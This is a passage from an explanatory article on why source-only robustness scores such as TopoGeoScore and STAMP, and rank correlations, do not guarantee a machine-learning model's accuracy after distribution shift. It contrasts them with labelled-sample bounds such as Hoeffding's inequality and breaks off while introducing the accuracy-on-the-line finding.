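# Robustness scores mistaken for guarantees of performance in deployment

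## What a score measures and what a guarantee needs

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers when the data differ from its training data. Researchers have devised many scores for judging robustness in advance. Most need no labelled examples from the place where the model will work, which is useful because labels cost money and a developer often has to pick a model before any exist. Such a score can help the developer choose, but it does not guarantee how often the chosen model will be right, and people have often read it as if it did. The same mistake occurs outside machine learning, for instance in drug approval and the rating of mortgage securities, when people use a convenient number in place of an outcome that nobody has observed yet.

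### Terms

A hypothetical developer uses chest X-rays from a university hospital to train a model to detect pneumonia, then sells the model to a rural clinic. *Source data* are the data the developer used to train and first test the model, here the hospital's X-rays. *Target data* are the data the model processes in actual use, here the clinic's X-rays. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two that can change how often the model is right, such as a difference in image quality caused by the clinic's older scanner.

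A *diagnostic score* is a number that indicates how a model is likely to behave without measuring that behaviour directly. One example is the model's average confidence in its own answers on the clinic's unlabelled X-rays. A *source-only score* is a diagnostic score calculated without any target data, labelled or unlabelled. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) uses one to rank checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. A *proxy metric* is any measured quantity that stands in for the one people care about. For example, agreement with a radiologist's written report may stand in for whether the patient had pneumonia.

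This literature often uses *rank correlation*, which measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. The usual version is Spearman's rho. Suppose a score ranks four checkpoints A, B, C, D from best to worst, and their true accuracies on target data are 95%, 94%, 92% and 93%. The orderings differ only in the last two places, and rho is 0.8. Rho would still be 0.8 if every accuracy were 40 points lower, because it depends only on the order.

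*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At an AUROC of 0.80, a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it 80% of the time. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but may sharply reduce the number of patients above a fixed alarm threshold.

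### Ordering, level and guarantee

A clinic that sees "90% accurate" in a brochure can read the figure in three ways. It can read it as an *ordering*, meaning that the model is better than a competitor with 87%, or as a *level*, meaning that the model will be right about nine times in ten at that clinic. It can also read it as a *guarantee*, which is a bound on performance for a named population, under named assumptions, with a stated chance that the bound is wrong. Brochures rarely give the population, the assumptions or that chance, so a reader who wants a guarantee has to guess them.

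An experiment on image classifiers shows how far models' accuracy on new images can differ from their benchmark scores, even when their ranking stays nearly the same. The benchmark was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was the standard test in computer vision for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the right object, under nearly the same instructions. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images, enough that chance alone would move a model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

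Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. The best model went from 83% to 72%. ResNet-152, a widely used network, went from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the much older AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both the old and new images, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both. The order changed somewhat at the very top, where the scores were nearly tied. The fourth-place model moved to first, and the former leader moved to third. Across all the models, the relationship was close to a straight line, with new accuracy equal to about 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points.

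Recht and colleagues could draw that line only because they had labels for the new images, and a slightly different choice of images moved it, so it can't be relied on to convert old scores to real ones. They made two further correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, varying only how strongly workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object. Average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original score with the photographs that workers picked most often, 3.2 points below it with a looser threshold, and 11.8 points below it with the set meant to match the original most closely. A detail of data cleaning that users of the models would not hear about thus changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

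The size of the main drop is open to dispute. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured how often workers selected each photograph and found a statistical bias in the way the replication had matched old images to new. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This matters a good deal for explaining why the models did worse, but less for someone relying on the old score as the level of accuracy to expect, since the models did get those 10,000 photographs wrong as often as reported.

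Sanmi Koyejo, a machine-learning researcher, builds on this experiment in *Compass and certificate*, an essay about benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers compare models. Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks are mostly talking about different uses of the same number. A development team uses a benchmark as a compass when it checks whether its latest change was an improvement, which requires only that the ordering of scores holds up. An outsider who uses it as a certificate that a system is fit for release needs the level of the score to be meaningful where the system will be used. It also matters whether the test measures what people wanted to know, which Koyejo calls the construct. A model could keep both its rank and its accuracy on fresh exam questions and still be no use to a patient.

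The essay's most policy-relevant point is about who is harmed by a mistake. A team that misreads its compass chases a gain that isn't there and wastes a training run, but the loss is its own and it can recover. When a certificate is wrong, an unready system reaches users who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo grants that a bad compass can also lead to harm eventually, but only through a later decision to release. He adds that a company can run a pilot before it commits, whereas a regulator often needs evidence up front, from firms that will tune their products to whatever threshold the rule sets.

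Koyejo treats the ImageNet result as proof that a ranking can survive a change of data, which is a weaker claim than saying that it will. If one developer trains heavily on material resembling the test and another does not, their ranking on the test may not hold elsewhere. A claim about ranking therefore needs its own evidence, though that evidence is easier to obtain than the evidence a guarantee requires.

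### Why source data alone are not enough

Suppose 30% of the clinic's X-rays come from a portable bedside machine, and the source data contain no images of that kind. The model is right on 95% of the other X-rays, which contribute 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5 percentage points, to its overall accuracy. The bedside images can contribute between 0 and 30 points, so overall accuracy at the clinic can be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

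A source-only score cannot narrow that range. It is calculated from the model and the source data, which are the same whether the true figure at the clinic is 66.5% or 96.5%, so any formula applied to them gives the same score in both cases.

The ends of the range are unlikely in practice. If the model got only half of the bedside images right, the total would be 81.5%, and experience with other portable machines might support a guess well above that. Because that experience comes from outside the source data, relying on it means making an assumption about the clinic, which has to be stated as part of any guarantee.

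Theorists have worked out quite precisely where the gap lies. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on a model's error in the new place. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as samples grow, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is easy to measure. The quantity d is a distance between the two sets of inputs, and it has an exact meaning. Take all the models of the type under study, and find the pair whose rate of disagreement with each other changes most between source and target. Half of d is the size of that change. Estimating it takes unlabelled X-rays from the clinic but no labels, because whether two models disagree has nothing to do with which of them is right. (A source-only score lacks even those unlabelled X-rays.)

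Lambda, the awkward term, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model of the given type achieves. Ben-David and colleagues compare the developer's model with the model that achieves it, the best joint model. The developer's model can be wrong at the clinic only where the joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement at the clinic exceeds their disagreement on source data by at most ½ d, and their disagreement on source data is at most the sum of their source errors. The developer's model therefore has a clinic error of at most its own source error, plus ½ d, plus the joint model's source and target errors, which sum to lambda.

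Suppose two people receive exactly the same mail, and 20% of it is newsletters. The first person marks newsletters as spam, and the second wants to read them. A spam filter that has learned the first person's preferences perfectly has zero source error, and the distance d is also zero because the mail is identical. But the filter is wrong on 20% of the second person's mail. Lambda is also 20%, because any filter must misjudge each newsletter for one of the two readers. If the second person had shared the first one's preferences, lambda would have been zero. The mail would be the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to collect target labels by asking the second person.

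Later work has not removed this obstacle. The 2017 paper *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* derives a different bound with a corresponding term and also concludes that one can neither control nor estimate that term without target labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found a training objective that eliminates a different part of the bound, the best error achievable on the source data. Lambda remains in the bound and is unavoidable in the worst case.

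*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) showed that even perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target data. That also requires an assumption about how labels relate to inputs in the new setting. To adapt the paper's example, suppose the clinic sees more cloudy X-rays than the university hospital did. Cloudy films may be more common there but as likely to indicate pneumonia as before, which is covariate shift. Or pneumonia may be more common there while sick patients' X-rays look the same as before, which is label shift. The unlabelled films can be the same in both cases while the model's error rate differs. Garg and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data, which did well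 in their experiments, but they said it must fail on some kinds of shift.

With the right assumption, accuracy at the clinic can be calculated. Suppose the source data do include bedside images, with 80% ordinary films, on which the model is 95% accurate, and 20% bedside films, on which it is 70% accurate. Source accuracy is then 90%. If the clinic has an equal mix of the two and nothing else differs, reweighting gives 82.5%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) develops a much more general version of this method for hospital records and lists its requirements. One is that the relation between a patient's features and the outcome be the same in both places, which the paper notes cannot be tested directly with the available data. Another is that the source data cover the kinds of patient who appear in the target. The clinic with 30% unfamiliar images fails this second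 requirement because the source data contain no images of that kind to reweight.

Plausible-sounding assumptions aren't always enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects impossibility theorems for methods that learn from source labels and unlabelled target data. In one of them, the resulting model can, with high probability, be wrong more than half the time, even though the labelling rule is the same for source and target and the distance between their inputs is small.

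### What a guarantee looks like

The way out is to label some target data. Suppose the clinic draws 300 X-rays at random from those it actually takes, establishes the right answer for each, and finds the model right on 270, or 90%. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, turns this into a floor:

true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

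Here n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the accepted chance of error. With n at 300 and δ at 0.05, the square root of 2.996 / 600 is 0.071, so the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy on its X-rays is at least 82.9%. The 95% describes the procedure, which produces a floor above the true accuracy at most one time in twenty.

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) derives this standard formula but recommends an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which is tighter when errors are rare. For 270 right out of 300, the exact floor is about 86.7%. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) sets a floor on accuracy with a slightly more cautious form of Hoeffding's inequality, which would give the clinic 82.2%. More labels raise the floor slowly. With 2,700 right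 out of 3,000, the standard formula gives 87.8%. None of these methods requires knowing how the model works or how the clinic differs from the university hospital.

The guarantee does require the developer to settle on the model before looking at the 300 cases, and this rule is easy to break. If the developer tries 20 models on the same cases and keeps the best, each of the 20 has had a chance to look good by luck. To get a floor that holds for all 20 at once, the developer has to divide the 5% among them, which widens the margin to 10 points and lowers the floor for a model that scores 90% to 80%. In practice reuse sometimes does little damage, but a guarantee can't assume this in advance. Recht and colleagues checked whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores of later models, and found that the later models lost less accuracy on new images than the earlier ones.

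The cases must also be independent random draws from the population in question. Langford calls independence the one assumption in this theory that nobody can verify. Ten X-rays of one patient, for example, are not ten independent cases. Ulichney and Coston discuss a subtler problem called selective labels. Hospitals often learn the true outcome only for patients whom a doctor chose to test, so a floor computed from three hundred such patients applies only to the kind of patients doctors choose to test.

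The floor applies only to the population that supplied the sample. ResNet-152's original ImageNet score was 78.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.9% to 78.7%, but its accuracy on the new photographs was 67.0%. The interval covered only sampling error on images of the original kind. Medical researchers use the term *external validation* for testing a model on labelled cases from a place or time other than the one it was built on. This is much better evidence than a source-only score, but a good result at a second hospital measures performance only at that hospital, and if the clinic buys a new scanner next year, its own 82.9% will no longer apply either. If the "right answer" for each X-ray was one radiologist's opinion, the clinic has a floor on agreement with that radiologist.

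Even a sound guarantee is usually about an average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of possible labels and uses labelled target cases to ensure that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate. In the example, the model has memorised 90% of the population during training and learned nothing that carries over to the rest. A guarantee of 90% coverage then holds, even though the method fails on every case the model has not seen. The clinic's floor has the same weakness, because the formula returns 82.9% whether the 30 errors are spread evenly over the 300 patients or all fall on the 30 patients over the age of eighty.

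## Scores computed from training-domain data alone

The rural clinic could set a lower bound on its model's accuracy because it had 300 labelled X-rays of its own. A developer choosing a model often has no labelled data from the place where it will be used, and sometimes has no customer yet. There may be dozens of candidates, since training software typically saves a checkpoint every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Many of these checkpoints perform about equally well on source data. Several research groups have proposed scores that rank them using source data alone.

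### From GeoScore to TopoGeoScore

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, looked for signs of robustness in how a network internally arranges its source images. Before an image classifier assigns a label, it converts the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. Each embedding can be thought of as a point in space, where images that the network processes similarly lie close together.

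The method starts with the embeddings of source images from one class, for example 100 photographs of horses. It links two photographs if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, and it gives closer pairs heavier links. The linked photographs form a graph, and the method builds a separate graph for each class.

One measurement, the log-determinant, describes the whole graph. It is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W holds the weights of the links, D holds the total weight at each point and I is the identity matrix. The log-determinant rises with the number of ways to join all the points without closing a loop, after a correction for how many links each point has. A chain of three horses joined by equal links has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 2, and a log-determinant of 0.69. A third link turns the chain into a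 triangle, with eigenvalues 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and raises the log-determinant to 0.81. Hazratian and Zia hypothesise that a robust network keeps each class simple, so lower values should be better.

The other measurement, Ollivier-Ricci curvature, describes the neighbourhood of each link:

curvature(u, v) = 1 − W₁(u, v) / d(u, v)

W₁ compares two equal amounts of sand, one spread evenly over the neighbours of horse u and the other over the neighbours of horse v. It is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn the first arrangement into the second, and d is the distance between the two horses. In the triangle, half of the sand already lies on the shared neighbour and the other half moves one step, so the curvature is 0.5. In the middle of a long chain, all of the sand moves one step, so the curvature is 0. A link that joins two clusters has negative curvature. High average curvature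 means that linked images share most of their neighbours, and the hope is that a slightly damaged image will then remain among images of its own class.

Hazratian and Zia standardised the log-determinant and the curvature by subtracting each one's average over the training run's checkpoints and dividing by its standard deviation. GeoScore is the standardised log-determinant minus the standardised curvature, and lower scores are better.

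TopoGeoScore, which Hazratian and colleagues published three months later, adds a measure of topological defects. These are mainly fragments, where a class falls into separate clumps, and loops, where a ring of points has no links across it. The full score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁T − w₂K + w₃Ω + w₄|T + K| + w₅Ω|T + K|

T, K and Ω are the standardised log-determinant, curvature and defects, and the weights must be non-negative. A low T should go with a high K, which makes T + K close to zero, so the term |T + K| penalises disagreement between the two.

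GeoScore gave its two ingredients equal weight. TopoGeoScore learns its weights by comparing the source embeddings with altered copies of them. Some alterations should be harmless, such as rotating the whole cloud of points or adding a little noise. Others destroy the structure, such as shuffling the class labels. The algorithm looks for weights that make the score hardly change after a harmless alteration and rise by at least 0.5 after a destructive one. This procedure doesn't use accuracy on target data, so only experiments can show whether the score is related to that accuracy. TopoGeoScore acknowledges that its proofs, which concern the stability of the score and the learning of its weights, do not establish such a relationship.

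Standardising measures each ingredient of the score against the other checkpoints in the same family, so a family of uniformly bad checkpoints gets about the same spread of scores as a family of good ones. No score can therefore show that a checkpoint is good enough. Hazratian and Zia make this point about GeoScore, which they intend for comparing checkpoints within a run, not for predicting accuracy across unrelated models.

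### Tests on one training run

The main test of TopoGeoScore uses a single training run. Hazratian and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and saved 21 checkpoints. They measured each checkpoint's accuracy on two target datasets. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered before their ImageNet study. CIFAR-10-C contains images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of severity.

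On CIFAR-10.1 the rank correlation between score and accuracy was -0.945, negative because a lower score is supposed to be better. The checkpoint with the lowest score was also the most accurate of the 21, at 89.75%. On CIFAR-10-C the correlation was only -0.641, but this understates how well the score ranks the checkpoints, because it pools the five severities into 105 entries, and each checkpoint appears five times with one score and five different accuracies. Within any one severity, the correlation was between -0.86 and -0.96, and the selected checkpoint was never more than half a point below the best.

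The same results show that the score is a poor guide to absolute accuracy. The selected checkpoint had the same score throughout, but its accuracy was 92.5% on the mildly damaged images and 70.5% on the badly damaged ones.

The ordering may also have been easy to get right. Hazratian and Zia, who report identical accuracies for what is evidently the same run, say that the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10.1 was the last one, from epoch 199. A developer who kept the final checkpoint without calculating anything would have done just as well. Accuracy tends to rise during training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with it.

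Hazratian and colleagues encountered this problem in a further test, on a network that sorts scientific papers by subject. One measure of clumping had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on papers from later years. After they controlled for training epoch and accuracy on source validation data, the correlation was -0.29. They warn that training progress inflates the uncorrected correlations in that test, but they did not apply the same correction to the headline figure of -0.945. Their main comparison also compares TopoGeoScore only with GeoScore and its own components, and leaves out source validation accuracy, which most developers would otherwise use.

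Simpler measures did at least as well in the GeoScore paper. The log-determinant had a correlation of -0.88 with accuracy, and curvature had a correlation of 0.68. Feature norm, the length of the embedding, reached -0.91, and anisotropy, which measures how unevenly the embeddings spread across directions, reached 0.93. With so few checkpoints, the gap between 0.88 and 0.93 doesn't show that the simpler measures are better. But their strong correlations are hard to reconcile with Hazratian and Zia's conclusion that geometry captures structure "not reflected by standard similarity or norm-based measures".

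Hazratian and Zia also tested the checkpoints on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs from a different collection. This harder test might have separated the score from training progress. The best checkpoint, from epoch 40, had 33.0% accuracy, and the one chosen by log-determinant, from epoch 20, had 32.5%. But the paper describes using the same checkpoints and the same CIFAR-10 embeddings in both tests. Because the log-determinant is computed from source data alone, it should be lowest at the same checkpoint each time, yet it is lowest at epoch 199 in one table and epoch 20 in the other. Something about the set-up must differ from the description, which makes this result hard to use.

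The remaining tests of TopoGeoScore involve families of five or six models, and for these Hazratian and colleagues report the separate ingredients instead of the learned combination. Across five image networks tested on damaged ImageNet photographs, the log-determinant and three other measures each had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. Only five of the 120 possible orderings of five models match the true order at least that closely, so each measure had about a 4% chance of reaching 0.90 by luck, and the researchers looked at ten or more measures. The log-determinant's correlation is also positive, whereas in the ResNet-18 run a lower log-determinant went with higher accuracy. If they mean the sign literally, the relationship reversed, and a score that penalizes complexity would rank these five networks nearly backwards.

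The other family of five consists of language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The target was a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words. Many measures correlated with the drop in accuracy between the ordinary test and this one, at around -0.9. Their correlation with accuracy on the hard pairs, which is what a user would care about, was weaker and sometimes inconsistent.

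### What a rank correlation leaves out

A rank correlation averages over all the candidate checkpoints, but a developer deploys only one. Suppose a score ranks 21 checkpoints in perfect order, except that it places the worst one first. Spearman's rho is still 0.73. Even with a rho of 0.945, as in the main TopoGeoScore result, the checkpoint ranked first could actually be as low as ninth.

Two scores can have correlations of similar strength with accuracy and still select checkpoints whose accuracy differs widely. In the figures that Hazratian and colleagues give for CIFAR-10.1, curvature alone has a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy, but the checkpoint with the highest curvature is only 71.25% accurate, 18.5 points below the best available checkpoint at 89.75%. GeoScore's correlation is hardly stronger, at -0.59, but it selects a checkpoint with 86.25% accuracy, 3.5 points below the best.

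The TopoGeoScore paper offers a second, less convincing example. When the weights were relearned on CIFAR-10-C without requiring the score to stay the same under harmless alterations, the correlation strengthened slightly, from -0.641 to -0.645, but the selected checkpoint's accuracy fell to 70.546%, 22 points below the best. The paper concludes that rank correlation alone can mislead. But 70.546% is also exactly the accuracy of the full TopoGeoScore's own choice at the highest severity. Most likely, both scores selected the same checkpoint, and the 22-point gap is the difference between light and heavy damage to the images. The conclusion is still right, but curvature is better evidence for it.

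Another of their variants shows how much information ranking discards. It gave all 105 entries almost the same score (the standard deviation was about 0.000003), yet the correlation was still -0.634.

The natural alternative to correlation is *regret*, the accuracy of the best candidate minus the accuracy of the one selected. *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020) argues for regret using the example of a pool in which a few models are far better than the rest, and the rest are nearly tied. A method that finds one of the good models has succeeded, even if it orders the others at random and its correlation is close to zero. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) keeps the correlation but gives extra weight to the candidates with the highest scores, since those are the ones a developer might choose. Some recent work reports both regret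 and rank correlation, including *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026), which ranks models for detecting abnormal sounds.

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated how much regret a published correlation allows. In this analysis there are K candidates and several tasks, and someone uses a score to pick a candidate for each task. With results on a scale from 0 to 1 and no ties, the largest possible average regret for a given Spearman's rho is

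K × ((1 − rho) / 4)^(1/3)

or 1, whichever is smaller. With 21 candidates, the result is 1 until rho exceeds about 0.9996, so anything below that is compatible with the worst conceivable choice on every task. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, has a reported correlation of 0.98 with human preferences over 38 models, and by this standard that guarantees nothing either.

These are worst cases that a real score will seldom come near. When Viola simulated scores with random errors, the regret was 31 to 180 times smaller than the bound for the ordinary Pearson correlation. The bound shows only that the correlation by itself doesn't rule out a bad choice. Viola recommends that researchers publish the scores and outcomes of every candidate, along with the regret of the decision the score is meant for, so that readers can see how much worse the outcome would have been if they had followed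 the score.

Even a published regret from one training run is a single observation. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much regret can vary. It compares two source-only rules for choosing a checkpoint, over 540 training runs with 51 checkpoints each. The usual rule takes the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on source validation data. The proposed rule considers every checkpoint within half a percentage point of that accuracy and takes the one whose predicted probabilities best fit the source data.

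On the 360 runs not used to develop the rule, the new rule raised average target accuracy by 0.21 points (95% interval -0.06 to 0.50). But it lowered target accuracy in 118 of all 540 runs, and by at least one point in 76 of those. In the worst twentieth of runs, the loss was about three points or more, so a developer who trains only one model could see a loss of that size even if the rule helps on average.

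Liu and colleagues also found a source-only rule that fails. On one benchmark, they chose checkpoints purely by how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy on source data. In about 95% of runs, this rule selected the checkpoint from step 0, before any training on the task. A model with very low accuracy is still well calibrated if its confidence is equally low. Average accuracy on the target was about 2%.

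### STAMP and its ranking guarantee

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, avoid internal geometry and look only at a model's answers. Their main application is chest X-rays, where each answer is a list of 14 probabilities, one for each kind of finding. The score is

STAMP = 1 − SV / AV

SV is the average squared distance between a model's answers for two X-rays of the same patient from different visits. AV is the same average for X-rays of two different patients. For ConvNeXt-B, the highest-scoring of the medical models, SV is 0.00514 and AV is 0.02643, which gives a score of 0.805.

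The reasoning is that posture, breathing and scanner settings vary between visits, and a model whose answer changes with them will probably do badly at another hospital. But sometimes the patient has changed. Only 9,927 of the 13,302 eligible pairs have identical recorded findings at both visits. Some of the differences in the other pairs are labelling mistakes, which is how the paper mostly interprets them, but a model's score also falls when it correctly detects a new pneumonia on the second visit.

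Mahbub and Biswas calculated STAMP for 44 models from 2,000 same-patient pairs and 2,000 different-patient pairs. They drew the pairs from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then compared the scores with the models' AUROC on four other collections. Rank correlations were 0.855 on VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, 0.851 on CheXpert from Stanford and 0.844 on MIMIC-CXR. On the fourth, RSNA, which covers only pneumonia, the correlation was 0.311. It rose to 0.663 when they computed the score from the models' pneumonia answers alone, but a developer can make that adjustment only if they know in advance which disease the customer cares about.

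Plain AUROC on the NIH data ranked the models about as well:

| Score | VinDr-CXR | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | RSNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.844 | 0.311 | 0.715 |
| AUROC on source data | 0.861 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.291 | 0.727 |

In the abstract, Mahbub and Biswas credit STAMP with the best average ranking among source-only methods. This claim holds because they class source AUROC as a labelled reference and not as a competitor. When they compare the methods' requirements, they list source AUROC as needing target labels, which "are by definition unavailable before deployment". But it needs labels only for the NIH images, which are the source data, and they needed those labels to train most of the models. STAMP removes the need for labels when someone receives a finished model without them. A developer who trained the model can already compute source AUROC,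 which did slightly better than STAMP on average.

The paper doesn't report how the top-scoring model compared with the best one on any of the four collections, so the regret is unknown. The largest errors it describes give some idea of the risk. DeiT-Base/16 has the fourth-highest STAMP score of the 44 models but ranks 24th on VinDr-CXR. The models in eighth and ninth place by STAMP came 28th and 30th.

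Mahbub and Biswas also present what they call a ranking guarantee. It rests on an approximation for a model's error rate on target data:

error ≈ 4 × (1 − STAMP) / STAMP + 2Ld / γ

Of two models, the one with the higher STAMP score is guaranteed to have an expected error no greater than the other's plus 8Ld/γ. Here L is the most that a model's answers can change per unit of change in the image, and d is a limit on the distance between source and target images. γ is the average gap between a model's typical answers for different classes, and the bound uses the smaller of the two models' gaps.

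Nobody using a source-only score can know how large that allowance is. Measuring d requires images from the target domain, and the paper gives no value for d and no upper limit on L. If the allowance exceeds 100 percentage points, the guarantee holds for any two models, including a perfect one and a useless one.

The part of the approximation that can be calculated is no more helpful. ConvNeXt-B, the best medical model in the study, has a score of 0.8054, which makes the first term 4 × 0.1946 / 0.8054, so its predicted error rate is about 97% before the shift term is added. At a score of 0.80 the first term reaches 100%, and only three of the 44 models score higher than that. The models perform far better than this, and one group of them averages an AUROC of 0.87 on VinDr-CXR. The formula is too loose to be informative about them. To bring the first term down to 10%, a model would need a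 STAMP score of about 0.976. The paper also includes a version, described as tighter, with exp(−γ²/8) as its first term. Under the paper's assumptions γ cannot exceed 2, so that term never falls below about 61%.

A more basic problem is that the approximation comes from an upper bound on error, and upper bounds can't rank two models. If one model's error is at most 97% and another's is at most 99%, either could be the better one. The proof gets a ranking by treating the bound as the error itself. It also requires that the gap between classes never shrink as STAMP rank rises. The paper tests this and reports a rank correlation of 0.73, which is a tendency with many exceptions. Finally, the proof that the score converges to a well-defined quantity assumes independent images from the same class. The paper acknowledges that this proof doesn't cover scores computed from repeated X-rays of one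 patient, which all the main medical results use.

### Warnings and abstracts

Hazratian and colleagues list "overreliance on a source-only diagnostic as a guarantee of target-domain robustness" as a possible harm of their score. This warning appears in the submission checklist that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference requires, near the end of a document of about forty pages, and an appendix on broader impact has a similar one. In the main text, they state under limitations that the score cannot capture shifts that leave no trace in the source data. The abstract contains neither warning and ends by presenting the results as "supporting practical checkpoint selection before deployment under distribution shift". In the GeoScore abstract, Hazratian and Zia call the selection "reliable".

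The contrast is sharper in the STAMP paper. Mahbub and Biswas say in the ethics statement that their results are meant for auditing and research, not for stand-alone clinical decisions, and they advise in the limitations section that STAMP be read as a ranking signal. Yet in the conclusion they recommend it as "a standard diagnostic for model deployment decisions in clinical and consumer AI", and elsewhere they write that it enables "zero-risk model rejection".

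In one experiment, a low STAMP score triggered an alarm that a model would fall below a chosen AUROC on VinDr-CXR. Every alarm was correct at the lower thresholds, but the experiment covered only a few dozen models on one collection. If there had been ten alarms, all of them correct, as many as 26% of future alarms could still be false, at 95% confidence. A false alarm only means that the developer loses a usable model. Patients are at risk from bad models that set off no alarm, and the share of alarms that are correct doesn't count those models.

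Liu and colleagues also prove a bound using Hoeffding's inequality, but they state its limits more plainly. They write in the introduction that their tolerance "controls empirical source accuracy, not target accuracy", and they repeat the restriction next to the bound.

### Choosing when no target data exist

Source-only scores can still help someone who has to ship a model before seeing any target data, if the scores add information beyond simple rules such as taking the last checkpoint or the one with the highest source accuracy. There is some evidence that STAMP does. Among models with similar AUROC on the NIH data, those with higher STAMP scores still tended to do better on VinDr-CXR, with a partial correlation of 0.545. Mahbub and Biswas found a stronger effect in 27 models trained on ImageNet. A version of the score correlated at between 0.905 and 0.984 with accuracy on five unusual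 sets of images, and between 0.66 and 0.95 after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy. The published comparisons don't show whether TopoGeoScore adds anything beyond those rules.

STAMP takes about 12 seconds per model on one graphics processor, and TopoGeoScore takes 5 to 15 minutes per checkpoint. This is fast enough for a developer to use a score as an early warning, as *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) proposes. That paper computes simple geometric markers from source data alone and looks for those that predict failure on other data. A bad score is then a reason to test the model further, and a false alarm leads to little more than an extra test.

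A score that is easy to compute can also produce a shortlist for more demanding tests. Viola studied this for robots, using a simulator for the score and trials on real hardware for the test. If the published success rates were exact, testing only a few candidates picked by the simulator would have saved between 21% and 100% of the hardware trials in seven of eight published studies, and none in the eighth.

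The clinic could do the same with the 44 X-ray models by testing only the three with the highest scores on its 300 labelled images. Because the score uses no data from the clinic, luck on those images can't have influenced the shortlist. Dividing the 5% chance of error among three models instead of 44 narrows the margin in Hoeffding's formula from 10.6 points to 8.3. If the score has left out the best model, the clinic will end up with a worse one, but the floor it calculates for that model will still be valid.

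## Accuracy on familiar data as a forecast of accuracy elsewhere

The simplest robustness score is a model's accuracy on source examples held out of training. Source AUROC, a closely related measure, ranked the 44 X-ray models about as well as STAMP did. Some researchers have gone beyond ranking and used source accuracy to predict how accurate a model will be on target data. On many standard tests, the prediction is within a percentage point or two of the actual accuracy.

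### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had found that models' accuracies on the old and new ImageNet test sets lay close to a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They tested each model on a source test set and a target test set and plotted one accuracy against the other.

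In most of their comparisons, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later dataset built to imitate it, the R² (the share of the variation the line explains) was 0.997. For 162 models that classify satellite images, it was 0.984, even though the test images came from later years and were scored by accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it less data moved it along the line but not off it. The Ben-David bound limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, but it doesn't imply that they will follow a line this closely.

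The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale would eventually run off the chart. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relationship is then

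probit(target accuracy) = slope × probit(source accuracy) + intercept

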